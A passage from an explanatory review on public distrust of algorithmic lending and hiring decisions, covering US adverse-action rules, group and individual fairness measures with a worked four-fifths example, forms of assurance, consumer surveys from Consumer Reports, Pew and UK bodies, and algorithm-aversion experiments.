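# Consumer distrust of algorithmic decisions and the demand for public verification of model fairness

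## What is being checked, and who sees the result

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines, such as a credit approval or a résumé screen. Banks, employers and public agencies use these systems to sort large numbers of applicants, who can rarely inspect them. Psychologists and designers study when people trust automated decisions, while computer scientists, lawyers and regulators develop ways to test whether the systems deserve that trust.

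In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a woman who is refused a car loan to the reasons. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, says that a lender using a complex model must give her the specific principal reasons and may not simply tell her that she missed the qualifying score. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so her notice may just read "age of automobile". The CFPB withdrew this document in May 2025, as listed in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but the duty to give reasons rests on the Act and on Regulation B, which implements it. The bureau rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026 but left the refusal notice requirements unchanged,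 according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

The refusal notice tells the applicant little about the system. She can't tell whether it predicts repayment well, because she sees one refusal and none of the loans that went bad. She also can't tell whether it treats men and women alike, which would take the records of hundreds of other applicants, or whether the same model scored everyone else. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model swapping" for a company running different models on different customers, which is hard to detect when the model is secret. Even the stated reasons for the refusal may be inaccurate. Some lenders derive them with methods that only approximate the model, and the CFPB warned that a lender may be unable to check the approximation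 when the model is hard to interpret.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The applicant's trust in the system is separate from how good the system is. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) defines trust as a person's willingness to use a system's results, and trustworthiness as a description of how the system functions on a particular task. Much of this literature is about people who use a tool, such as a loan officer deciding whether to follow a recommendation. The applicant has no such choice. The researchers John Lee and Katrina See define trust in a way that fits her better, as a willingness to be vulnerable to what an automated system does when the outcome is uncertain. Her trust shows in whether she applies, and in whether she accepts a refusal or fights it.

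Lee and See introduced the idea of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well a system performs. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) describes how people over-rely on a system when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness, and leave a good system unused when their trust falls short. A loan applicant who trusts a model too much may accept a wrong refusal without complaint, while one who trusts it too little may never apply to a lender that would have said yes. A bank that persuades more customers to trust its model therefore leaves them worse off if the model is bad.

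*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) expresses calibration as an equation, in which trust is appropriate when perceived trustworthiness equals actual trustworthiness. But the two can match by luck, as when someone who trusts every bank is right about the good ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) adds a causal condition: trust is warranted if a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. The same applies to distrust, so an applicant who would distrust any machine, however good, holds an unwarranted distrust even when the machine she faces is bad.

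*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) classes the labels, performance figures and explanations that companies use to reassure people as "trustworthiness cues". It counts a cue as warranted only if it reflects a real property of the system and leads people to well-calibrated judgments about that property. For a whole industry, it also requires that companies be likely to use the cue truthfully. A badge that a bank would display whether or not its model worked meets none of these conditions. Good engineering that the public cannot see is not enough either. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a perfectly safe system that nobody understands leads to blind acceptance or blanket rejection.

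### One bank, several measures of fairness

People can calibrate their trust in a model only if they have something to check it against. Accuracy is fairly simple to check, for example by counting the loans that went bad, but fairness has no single measure. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) cite a catalogue of more than 20 formal definitions in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The two kinds that matter most here are group fairness, which compares outcomes or error rates between groups such as men and women, and individual fairness, which requires that similar people get the same decision, whatever group they belong to.

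Say the bank receives applications from 200 men and 200 women, and its system selects 100 of the men and 70 of the women for a loan. The selection rates are 50% and 35%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, here 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Now suppose someone could know which applicants were qualified, meaning they would repay. The system selected 90 of the 120 qualified men and 60 of the 80 qualified women.

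| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of all applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Selected, out of the qualified | 90 of 120 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Selected, out of the unqualified | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) |
| Qualified, out of the selected | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Qualified, out of the refused | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 130 (15%) |

All five rows describe the same 400 decisions. The bank does badly on demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. It does perfectly on equal opportunity, which requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance, because it approved 75% of qualified applicants in both groups. Men could object to the result in the bottom row, since a refused man is about twice as likely as a refused woman to have deserved the loan.

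The usual threshold for an impact ratio is the four-fifths rule. It comes from hiring guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, but the arithmetic is the same for loans. The EEOC (2024) generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The bank's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, and the bank would have had to select 80 women to pass. The guidelines allow exceptions to this rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. In the example, the gap of 15 percentage points is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the bank had selected 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.70, but the gap would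 be less than one standard error.

Lawyers disagree about whether an unequal ratio is itself a violation or only evidence of one. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to consider race to avoid being sued. It would still allow statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for years found the bans on unequal treatment and unequal impact compatible, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The opinion acknowledges that the guidelines remain in effect, but the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported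 in October 2026. Lending rules have moved in the same direction. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has stated that the credit law contains no "effects test", and NCLC describes a pending lawsuit that seeks to overturn the change.

### Why the measures conflict

The bank cannot fix its impact ratio by making its model more accurate. A perfectly accurate model would select exactly the 120 qualified men and the 80 qualified women, giving selection rates of 60% and 40% and an impact ratio of 0.67, slightly worse than before. The ratio is low because the base rates differ. The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, which is 60% for men and 40% for women.

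Algebra shows how general this is. Let *b* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the chance that a qualified member is selected, and *f* the chance that an unqualified member is selected. The group's selection rate is *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*). If *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, the gap between their selection rates is (*t* − *f*) times the gap between their base rates. That gap is zero only when the base rates are equal or *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the system is no better than a lottery at identifying qualified people. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports the same result formally. The bank could still equalize the selection rates while selecting 75% of qualified applicants, but it would have to select 40 unqualified women instead of the current 10. An unqualified woman would then have a 33% chance of a loan, against 12.5% for an unqualified man.

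A related result underlies the best-known dispute in the field, over COMPAS, a system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants. The company behind COMPAS answered that the right test was calibration, meaning that a given score should stand for the same risk in every group (a property of scores, unrelated to calibrated trust), and showed that COMPAS met it. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) explains why both sides could have a point. When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no system can be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups. The paper concludes that a company cannot protect itself by meeting every criterion at once. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) softens this a little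 by adjusting a model's outputs so that it violates each of several measures only slightly, though someone still has to decide how large a violation is tolerable.

The measures also differ in what an outsider would need to check them. Checking the impact ratio requires only a list of applicants, their groups and the decisions. Checking equal opportunity requires the true outcome for everyone, including the people the system turned down, as *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) points out. The bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The example assumes that it refused 30 qualified men and 20 qualified women, but a real bank would have to estimate those numbers, and its estimates could be disputed.

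These measures don't show whether the one woman with the refusal letter was treated fairly. The bank could select 75% of qualified women and still treat two women with near-identical finances differently. Individual fairness, which requires similar applicants to be treated similarly, addresses her case, but someone has to define "similar". Yadav and colleagues define it by a distance between applicants that an expert in the field can supply, for instance one that compares income and debts and gives no weight to race or gender. Under that distance, changing only the sex on her form should not change the decision. Yet a bank could pass this test and still have an impact ratio of 0.70 if the women who applied had lower incomes on average. A claim that a model is "verified as fair" therefore means little unless the verifier names the measure used.

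### Forms of assurance

Specifying the fairness measure determines what is checked, but not who checks it or who has to trust the checker. Every form of assurance involves evidence, such as the model, applicants' records or test results, and a verdict that somebody draws from it. Public verification means that people outside both the company and the state can check the verdict, and ideally the evidence too. In a regulator-only review, a public authority sees the evidence but the people affected do not.

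| Form | What it addresses | Who sees the evidence | What the applicant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | One decision | The company; the applicant sees only the stated reasons | The reasons, with no way to test them against the model |
| Appeal or human review | One decision | The reviewer, usually on the company's staff | A new decision, perhaps with reasons |
| Published audit | Usually group outcomes | The auditor and the company | Summary figures, such as impact ratios |
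| Certification label | Whatever criteria the certifier sets | The certifier | A mark |
| Regulator-only review | Whatever the law or the authority requires | The authority | At most a public statement or penalty |
| Cryptographic proof | One exactly stated property of the model | Only the company sees the model; the customer holds a proof | A verdict that she can check herself |

Neither explanations nor appeals measure a system's fairness across applicants. They reflect older ideas about just treatment, which Starke and colleagues trace to research on organizations. Informational fairness includes giving people reasons, and procedural fairness covers consistent rules and the chance to have a decision reversed. A woman may value both an explanation and an appeal even if they reveal nothing about the other 399 applicants.

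With an audit, a label or a regulator's review, the applicant can trust the certifier instead of the bank's model. Her trust may still be poorly calibrated, because the certifier might not withdraw the mark if the model got worse, or she might not hear about it. A published audit gives her more to go on, since she or a journalist can compare a figure such as 0.70 with another bank's. Unless the underlying records are public too, she still has to believe that the auditor counted correctly.

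Cryptographic proofs are meant to remove the need for a trusted middleman. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a bank could keep its model secret and still give each customer something to check. Yadav and colleagues, who argue that consumers' distrust calls for public verification, designed their system to prove individual fairness in this way. Such a proof could assure the woman that her sex, taken by itself, did not decide her application, but it would not give her any information about the bank's impact ratio.

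## What consumers say they want: the 2025 Consumer Reports survey

The argument for public verification starts from the claims that consumers distrust automated decisions and would trust them more if outsiders could check the systems. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) bears on both claims. The American nonprofit, which tests products and lobbies for consumer protection, commissioned a survey of 4,073 US adults about AI at banks, lenders, insurers and other financial companies, and finished its full analysis in April 2026.

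NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, collected the answers between September 12 and October 16, 2025. It drew the sample from AmeriSpeak, its panel recruited from randomly selected households. This avoids the main weakness of open online polls, where anyone can volunteer. Most people answered online, 231 answered by phone, and 153 took the survey in Spanish. NORC weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, gender, race, education and other traits. The margin of error is about two percentage points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

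Consumer Reports, which sponsored the 2025 survey, has a stake in the results. Its *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*, on a 2024 survey, backs state laws that would make companies explain automated decisions. Its *Mapping the Accountability Gap in AI-Powered Financial Services* cites the 2025 survey and lays the groundwork for the organization's own standard for evaluating AI in finance. The sample is sound, but an advocacy group chose which remedies the survey listed.

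### Discomfort and uncertainty

Respondents rated how comfortable they would be with AI in eight situations. Eight in ten were comfortable with AI that finds the fastest way through traffic, and 62% with AI that flags possible fraud and freezes accounts. Only 33% were comfortable with AI that sets a loan's interest rate from their credit score, income and shopping patterns. AI that approves or denies mortgage applications came last, at 20%, and 46% said it would make them very uncomfortable. These figures leave out people who said a situation did not apply to them. Experience with chatbots made little difference where money was at stake. Among recent chatbot users, 47% were very comfortable with AI driving directions, compared with 25% of other people. Only 6% of recent chatbot users and 4% of other people were very comfortable with an algorithm that sets insurance premiums from data collected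 by the customer's car.

Three-quarters of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to unfair treatment of groups, and 31% were very concerned. But when Consumer Reports asked how AI would affect bias and discrimination, only 26% said it would increase them, while 18% said it would reduce them, 16% expected no effect, and 39% were unsure. So roughly half or more of respondents were concerned without predicting an increase. These answers are compatible, because a person can worry about unfair treatment without expecting it, or worry that AI will preserve the bias lenders already have.

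Bias also ranked low when people had to choose which risks worried them most. Respondents could pick up to three of AI's biggest risks from a list of nine, and 16% picked increased bias. Errors were the most common choice, at 45%, and 28% picked decisions that are hard to understand or challenge. On the matching list of benefits, a larger share, 23%, picked reduced bias. Much of the 75% seems to reflect a worry that people share when someone raises it but that fewer would raise themselves.

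A fairness test result might sway the 39% who are unsure more easily than it would sway people who are sure that lenders' models discriminate, because the unsure group has no settled view to overturn. The survey can't confirm this, since no respondent saw a test result.

### How the wording changes the answer

The 20% figure for mortgages is the most striking number in the survey, but it depends heavily on the question asked. In March 2025, when Consumer Reports (2025) asked about AI in financial services "like credit scoring and fraud detection", most respondents approved. The four questions below all concern AI and credit.

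| What people judged | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI that approves or denies mortgage applications | Adults to whom it applied, fall 2025 | 20% comfortable |
| Whether financial companies would use AI responsibly in loan and credit decisions | All adults, fall 2025 | 35% trust them completely or somewhat |
| AI in credit scoring, fraud detection and the like | All adults, March 2025 | 52% approve: 7% without restriction, 45% if humans oversee it |
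| Their experience when they met an automated credit decision | The 16% who knew of one, fall 2025 | 37% positive, 34% negative, 29% no opinion |

The March question combined credit scoring with fraud detection, which is popular. Among people who had encountered AI in a fraud alert, 70% felt positive about it. The March question also let respondents approve on the condition of human oversight, while the mortgage question included no such condition. A respondent who wants a loan officer to make the final decision could truthfully answer "approve" to the March question and "uncomfortable" to the mortgage question.

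Consumer Reports calls the contrast between the 37% and the 20% particularly interesting, but it does not establish that people come to accept automated decisions once they experience them. About 650 respondents said they had experienced an automated credit decision, so the gap between 37% positive and 34% negative is smaller than one standard error. The question was how they felt about their experience with the financial company, so the answers may reflect whether they got the card more than who or what decided. A mortgage is also a much bigger decision than a credit card. Finally, this group included only people who knew, or thought they knew, that a computer had judged them, so anyone a model refused without their knowledge could not report a bad experience with it.

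The figures also don't support the statement in Consumer Reports' summary that the majority of people who notice AI in their financial services report negative experiences. Fewer than half felt negative in each of the seven situations. The highest figure was 42%, for customer service chatbots.

### Which checks people would require

The survey's most useful question for public verification asked which actions the rules should require when financial companies test their AI systems for bias. Respondents could choose more than one action. In the table, each party's column includes people who lean toward that party, and the "neither" column includes people whose leaning is unknown.

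| Required action | All | Democrats | Neither | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate the cause of any bias | 52% | 61% | 42% | 49% |
| Let independent organizations test the systems | 50% | 59% | 36% | 47% |
| Report the results publicly | 49% | 58% | 39% | 43% |
| Compensate affected customers | 48% | 58% | 41% | 40% |
| Report the results to government regulators | 38% | 45% | 28% | 36% |

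Only 4% said the rules should not require any bias testing, and 18% were unsure. Support for every item was highest among Democrats, but the items ranked in nearly the same order across parties. Reporting to regulators came last in all three groups, seven points behind publication among Republicans and 13 among Democrats.

Support for independent testing varies more by income and education than by party. In households earning $100,000 or more, 64% would require companies to allow independent testing, against 37% in households earning less than $30,000. The figures are also 64% for people with a bachelor's degree and 37% for those who stopped at high school. Consumer Reports finds that these gaps remain statistically significant after controlling for respondents' other characteristics. The people least likely to demand an audit are often those for whom being refused credit matters most. In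 the poorest households, 27% named greater access to credit among their top priorities for financial services, against 10% in the richest. Part of the gap may arise because fewer people in the lower-income and less-educated groups have heard of bias testing.

A separate question asked what would increase people's trust in a financial company's use of AI:

- the option to opt out of AI-based decisions, 53%
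- independent audits of the AI systems, 51%
- a simple way to dispute or appeal AI decisions, 50%
- public reporting on accuracy and bias testing, 46%
- oversight and enforcement by government agencies, 33%

Another 3% already trusted the companies, and 18% said nothing would help them do so. This second share was 26% in the poorest households and 10% in the richest, and it was higher among the young than the old. So by their own account, people with little money are the least likely to be reassured by a label or a published audit.

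The first and third items on the list give people some control over their own cases but don't involve verification. Consumer Reports also asked on what conditions people would let financial companies use their personal data in AI systems, and control again ranked above testing. The most popular conditions, at 44% each, were that the company does not share or sell the data and that the customer can delete it at any time. Evidence that someone had tested the system for fairness and accuracy ranked last of six, at 31%.

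People also want explanations whether AI or a person makes the decision. After being refused a loan, 63% would want a list of all the factors and how much each mattered if AI had made the decision, and 61% would want one if people had. Such a list would go well beyond the refusal notice that American law requires. The complaint is about lending in general, so replacing the model with a loan officer would not resolve it.

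### Public results or a regulator's review

These answers can be read as a preference for public checking over checking by regulators alone. Publication scored 11 points higher than reports to regulators, and public reporting scored 13 points higher than government enforcement. Consumer Reports emphasizes this pattern, which appears again in a question about AI agents that handle money for customers. In that question, 23% said that knowing a government agency regulated the agent would make them more comfortable, the lowest share for any of the 11 safeguards listed.

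But respondents could tick several boxes, so everyone who ticked regulators may also have ticked publication. In that case, 11% of adults want published results without a report to regulators, and nobody wants a report to regulators without publication. The two groups might also overlap much less. The regulator option did not specify that the results would be kept secret, so a respondent who ticked it was not choosing a confidential review. And 38% is a large minority to support any single rule.

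Low support for regulators could also mean that people think the regulators they have are weak. In the same survey, 57% said that current laws and regulations do not adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial services, and only 8% said that they do. For decisions made by AI, 38% wanted stronger protections and 4% wanted weaker ones. These answers do not suggest that the public wants the state to stay out. Consumer Reports overstates the low support when it says that people were less likely to hold government agencies responsible for fair AI than any other party. Agencies came fourth of six at 22%, behind financial companies (46%), technology companies and independent watchdogs (29% each), but ahead of consumers themselves and advocacy groups.

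*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, supports the idea that confidence is the problem. In the survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, slightly more than the 59% who had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

That confidence shifts with politics. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Confidence alone does not explain why Democrats were more eager than Republicans to send test results to regulators in the fall of 2025, by 45% to 36%. People may want an agency to have the results even if they doubt what it will do with them.

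None of the survey's options offered the strongest form of public verification either, which would give people the records or the model, or a proof they could check themselves. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the 49% who want published results also want to see the evidence. Experiments that vary who issues a certification label come closer to measuring which issuers people trust.

### Earlier American surveys

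Americans were uneasy about automated credit decisions well before chatbots became popular. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* reports a survey of 4,594 adults from May and June 2018. Of those surveyed, 68% found it unacceptable to use an automated "personal finance score" to help businesses decide whether to offer someone loans or discounts. The score would draw on many kinds of data about a person's behavior, including behavior unrelated to money.

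Pew Research Center found that 54% of the same people thought the score would be effective at identifying good customers, but only 32% thought it would be fair to consumers, the widest gap among the four systems in the survey. Proving that the score was accurate would therefore have addressed few of the objections. When objectors explained their reasons in their own words, 26% mentioned privacy, 20% said that online data does not represent a person accurately, and 15% said that such a score could be unfair or discriminatory. Later experiments on hiring and court decisions examined such objections more directly.

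Black and Hispanic respondents were also more likely than white respondents to consider the score fair, at 45% and 47% compared with 25%. The order reversed for a program that rates prisoners up for parole, which 61% of Black respondents and 49% of white respondents called unfair. In the 2025 survey, 32% of Black respondents named reduced bias as a priority for financial services, compared with 20% to 22% of respondents in each of the other groups. Together, the two surveys suggest that caring about bias does not make people reject a lending algorithm, possibly because they are comparing it with the loan officers they know.

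Pew Research Center also asked in 2018 whether computer programs can be free of human bias. Of those surveyed, 58% said that programs will always reflect some bias, and 40% said that they can be designed without it. When Consumer Reports asked about bias in 2025 and offered "unsure" as an answer, 39% chose it. The questions differ, but some people in the 2018 survey may have picked a side because they had no "unsure" option.

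In May 2024 NORC surveyed 2,022 adults for Consumer Reports' *Many Americans concerned about AI, algorithms*. Of those surveyed, 39% said they would be very uncomfortable if banks used AI or algorithmic programs to decide whether they qualified for a loan, and 45% if a program had a role in their job interview. If a program had decided whether to interview them, 83% would want to know what information it used, and 91% would want a way to correct mistakes in that information.

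A second survey that year, Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2024), asked about AI in lending. It surveyed about 860 people who had applied for a loan or been repaying one in the previous two years. Before the survey, 60% did not know that lenders use AI in loans and credit approvals. Only 5% recalled a lender telling them that AI had played a part in a decision about them. Respondents' biggest concerns were the lack of human oversight (57%), privacy (54%) and errors (44%), while 28% were concerned about bias.

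In 2025, 16% named bias, a smaller share than in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 2024 question went only to borrowers and listed six concerns, while the 2025 question went to everyone and listed nine risks. The rankings can be compared. In both years far more people chose errors than bias, and in the 2018 survey privacy ranked well ahead of discrimination, so a bias audit addresses one of the public's smaller concerns about lending models.

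### Britain and other countries

The American doubts about government are less evident in the UK. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). More than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety (Computer Weekly, *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*). That question compared regulators with companies, so it doesn't show whether Britons would accept a regulator that didn't publish its findings.

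The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a newer survey of 5,026 people in April 2026 for its *AI Consumer Research*. Respondents could rank up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI tools to manage their finances. Clear rules protecting them if something went wrong came first at 32%, just ahead of a proven record of accuracy at 30%. An easy way to opt out or speak to a human drew 22%, and a recommendation from an impartial expert 10%. Twenty-four percent said nothing on the list would make them more likely to use the tools.

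The British respondents ranked legal protection first, while Americans ranked government enforcement last. The difference is partly due to the questions. The FCA asked about tools that people choose to use, such as a program that suggests a cheaper insurance policy, whereas a loan applicant does not choose the model used to assess her. "Clear rules protecting me" also sounds more appealing than "oversight and enforcement by government agencies", even where that enforcement is how the rules are put into effect. The British sample came from an online panel with quotas for age, region and other traits, which is a weaker method than NORC's. Still, bias ranked last of 12 concerns there too, with 42% of respondents highly concerned about it, compared with 68% for misuse of personal data.

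The share of British people concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022–23 to 59% in 2024–25, according to NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, which draws on the Ada Lovelace survey. People from lower socioeconomic backgrounds were less likely to trust AI systems, which fits the American finding that poorer households are harder to reassure.

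Americans may be unusually wary of AI. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked the question, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Distrust of AI companies, however, appears in both the US and Europe. Three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026), and *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, 2026) describes surveys in Europe and the US in which distrust extends to the technology executives who promote AI. A company that vouches for its own model is therefore at a disadvantage in both places.

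Which institution uses a model seems to matter nearly everywhere. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and concluded that trust in an institution can stand in for confidence in its AI. The model's purpose matters too. In the UK government's tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between pairs of AI uses with different stated risks and benefits. They disliked AI that assesses a person's risk of failing to repay a loan but favored AI that identifies people who need financial support, though both might use much the same data. The use generally swayed them more than the stated risks or benefits. Assurance that a lender's model is fair might therefore do little to win over people who dislike its purpose.

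### What people say and what they do

All of these figures are stated preferences, so they don't show what a borrower would do. The wider literature has much the same limitation, since surveys make up nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, and survey experiments another 12%.

General unease about AI does not necessarily keep people from using it. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. In the same 2026 survey, 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure. Chatbots are only partly comparable to algorithmic lending decisions, because people can try a chatbot at little risk and drop it, while an applicant for a car loan cannot shop around for a fair model in the same way.

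The questions in the 2025 survey also left out tradeoffs. When 53% of respondents said that being able to opt out of an AI decision would raise their trust, they had not been told that opting out might mean a slower answer or a costlier loan. When they ranked their priorities for financial services, 44% chose lower costs and 22% chose less biased decisions. Some people who want published audits would probably still take a cheaper loan from a lender without one, but Consumer Reports did not ask about that choice.

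Consumer Reports asked whether independent audits would increase people's trust in a company's use of AI, and 51% said yes. The question also didn't specify what the auditors would find, though calibrated trust would depend on the findings. A bank with an impact ratio of 0.70 could commission an audit, publish it and advertise truthfully that an independent firm had examined its model.

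## Why people reject an algorithm that made a mistake: the forecasting experiments

An honest audit reports a model's errors along with its successes, and seeing errors can turn people against a model that is better than the alternative. Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the tendency to reject an algorithm's judgment even when it is more accurate than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) traced part of this tendency to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. They ran five studies with about 2,400 people, some in a university laboratory and some online.

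### The 2015 studies

In the first study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about each of several real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each applicant had done relative to classmates, as a percentile. They learned that the admissions office also had a statistical model that forecast the same outcomes from the same facts.

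The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups before a practice round of 15 applicants. One group made forecasts and then saw the true results, and another saw the model's forecasts and the true results. A third group saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then made forecasts for 10 more applicants and could earn $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all 10.

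The model was the better choice for every group. On average, its forecasts would have earned $1.78 and missed by 22 percentiles, compared with $1.38 and 27 percentiles for the participants' own. Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance bet on it, but most of those who had seen it perform bet on the human instead. Judging by the paper's statistical tests, people in the first study who saw both sets of forecasts chose the model roughly 40 percentage points less often than people who never saw it perform.

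The gap shrank in other settings but did not disappear. In two online studies, participants forecast how US states rank by number of departing airline passengers. People made nearly twice as much error as the model on this task, and the tests imply gaps of about 13 and 15 points. In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so they had no pride in their own judgment to protect, and the gap was still about 24 points.

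Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's and a human's forecasts saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

### Why an algorithm's error costs it more

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow detour on a hunch will probably trust such hunches again, but may stop trusting a navigation system that picks the same detour. In the first study, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and estimated how often the model would come within five percentiles, and their answers fit this account.

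| What people saw in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves | Model forecasts they expected to be within five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% |

Watching the model make forecasts lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point. Making their own forecasts and seeing them fail lowered their confidence in themselves by less, and that drop was small enough to be due to chance. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human's forecasts.

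The model's average earnings of $1.78, shown in the last column, mean that about 18% of its forecasts were close enough to earn money. People who had seen the model forecast therefore judged its accuracy better than people who had not, which suggests that they were not simply being unfair to it. However, those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own overestimated themselves, expecting about 32% of their own forecasts to be close enough when about 14% were.

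In these studies the model and the human made different errors, but Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) made the errors identical in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. Their 594 participants read about a college test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm overlooked 16 of 30 students who had failed to graduate. When the college normally relied on officers, people rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the officer's at 4.23. When the college normally relied on algorithms, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. Part of the penalty may therefore come from unfamiliarity, and if so, that part should fade as automated decisions become routine.

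People may also expect an algorithm to keep making the same mistake. In the 2015 studies, participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five experiments with 1,167 people, who used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning.

### How much control people need

In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same team (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people in a laboratory to forecast high school students' percentiles on a math test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up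 to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

The researchers then shrank the permitted adjustment, with 816 people online.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting people adjust a forecast by up to two percentiles had almost the same effect on their willingness to use the algorithm as letting them adjust it by up to 10, even though a two-percentile change does little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. Those allowed 10 percentiles changed the forecasts by only five on average.

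A third study tested whether the effect lasted after people learned how large their errors were. More than 80% of participants in every group then chose to use the model in some form for a second round. Those who chose to adjust it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who left it alone. People who could change it without limit were off by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves were off by 24.5.

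Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, forecasting hourly bicycle rentals. Of the people who could alter the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose to use it, compared with 51% of those who could not alter them. The researchers also showed some participants charts of how the model weighed the temperature, the time of day and other factors. The charts made little difference, with 64% of those who saw them choosing the model, against 60% of those who did not. With 280 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit from the charts, but it gives little support to the hope that explaining a model will work as well as letting people adjust its forecasts.

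### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants, and then everyone could revise their guess.

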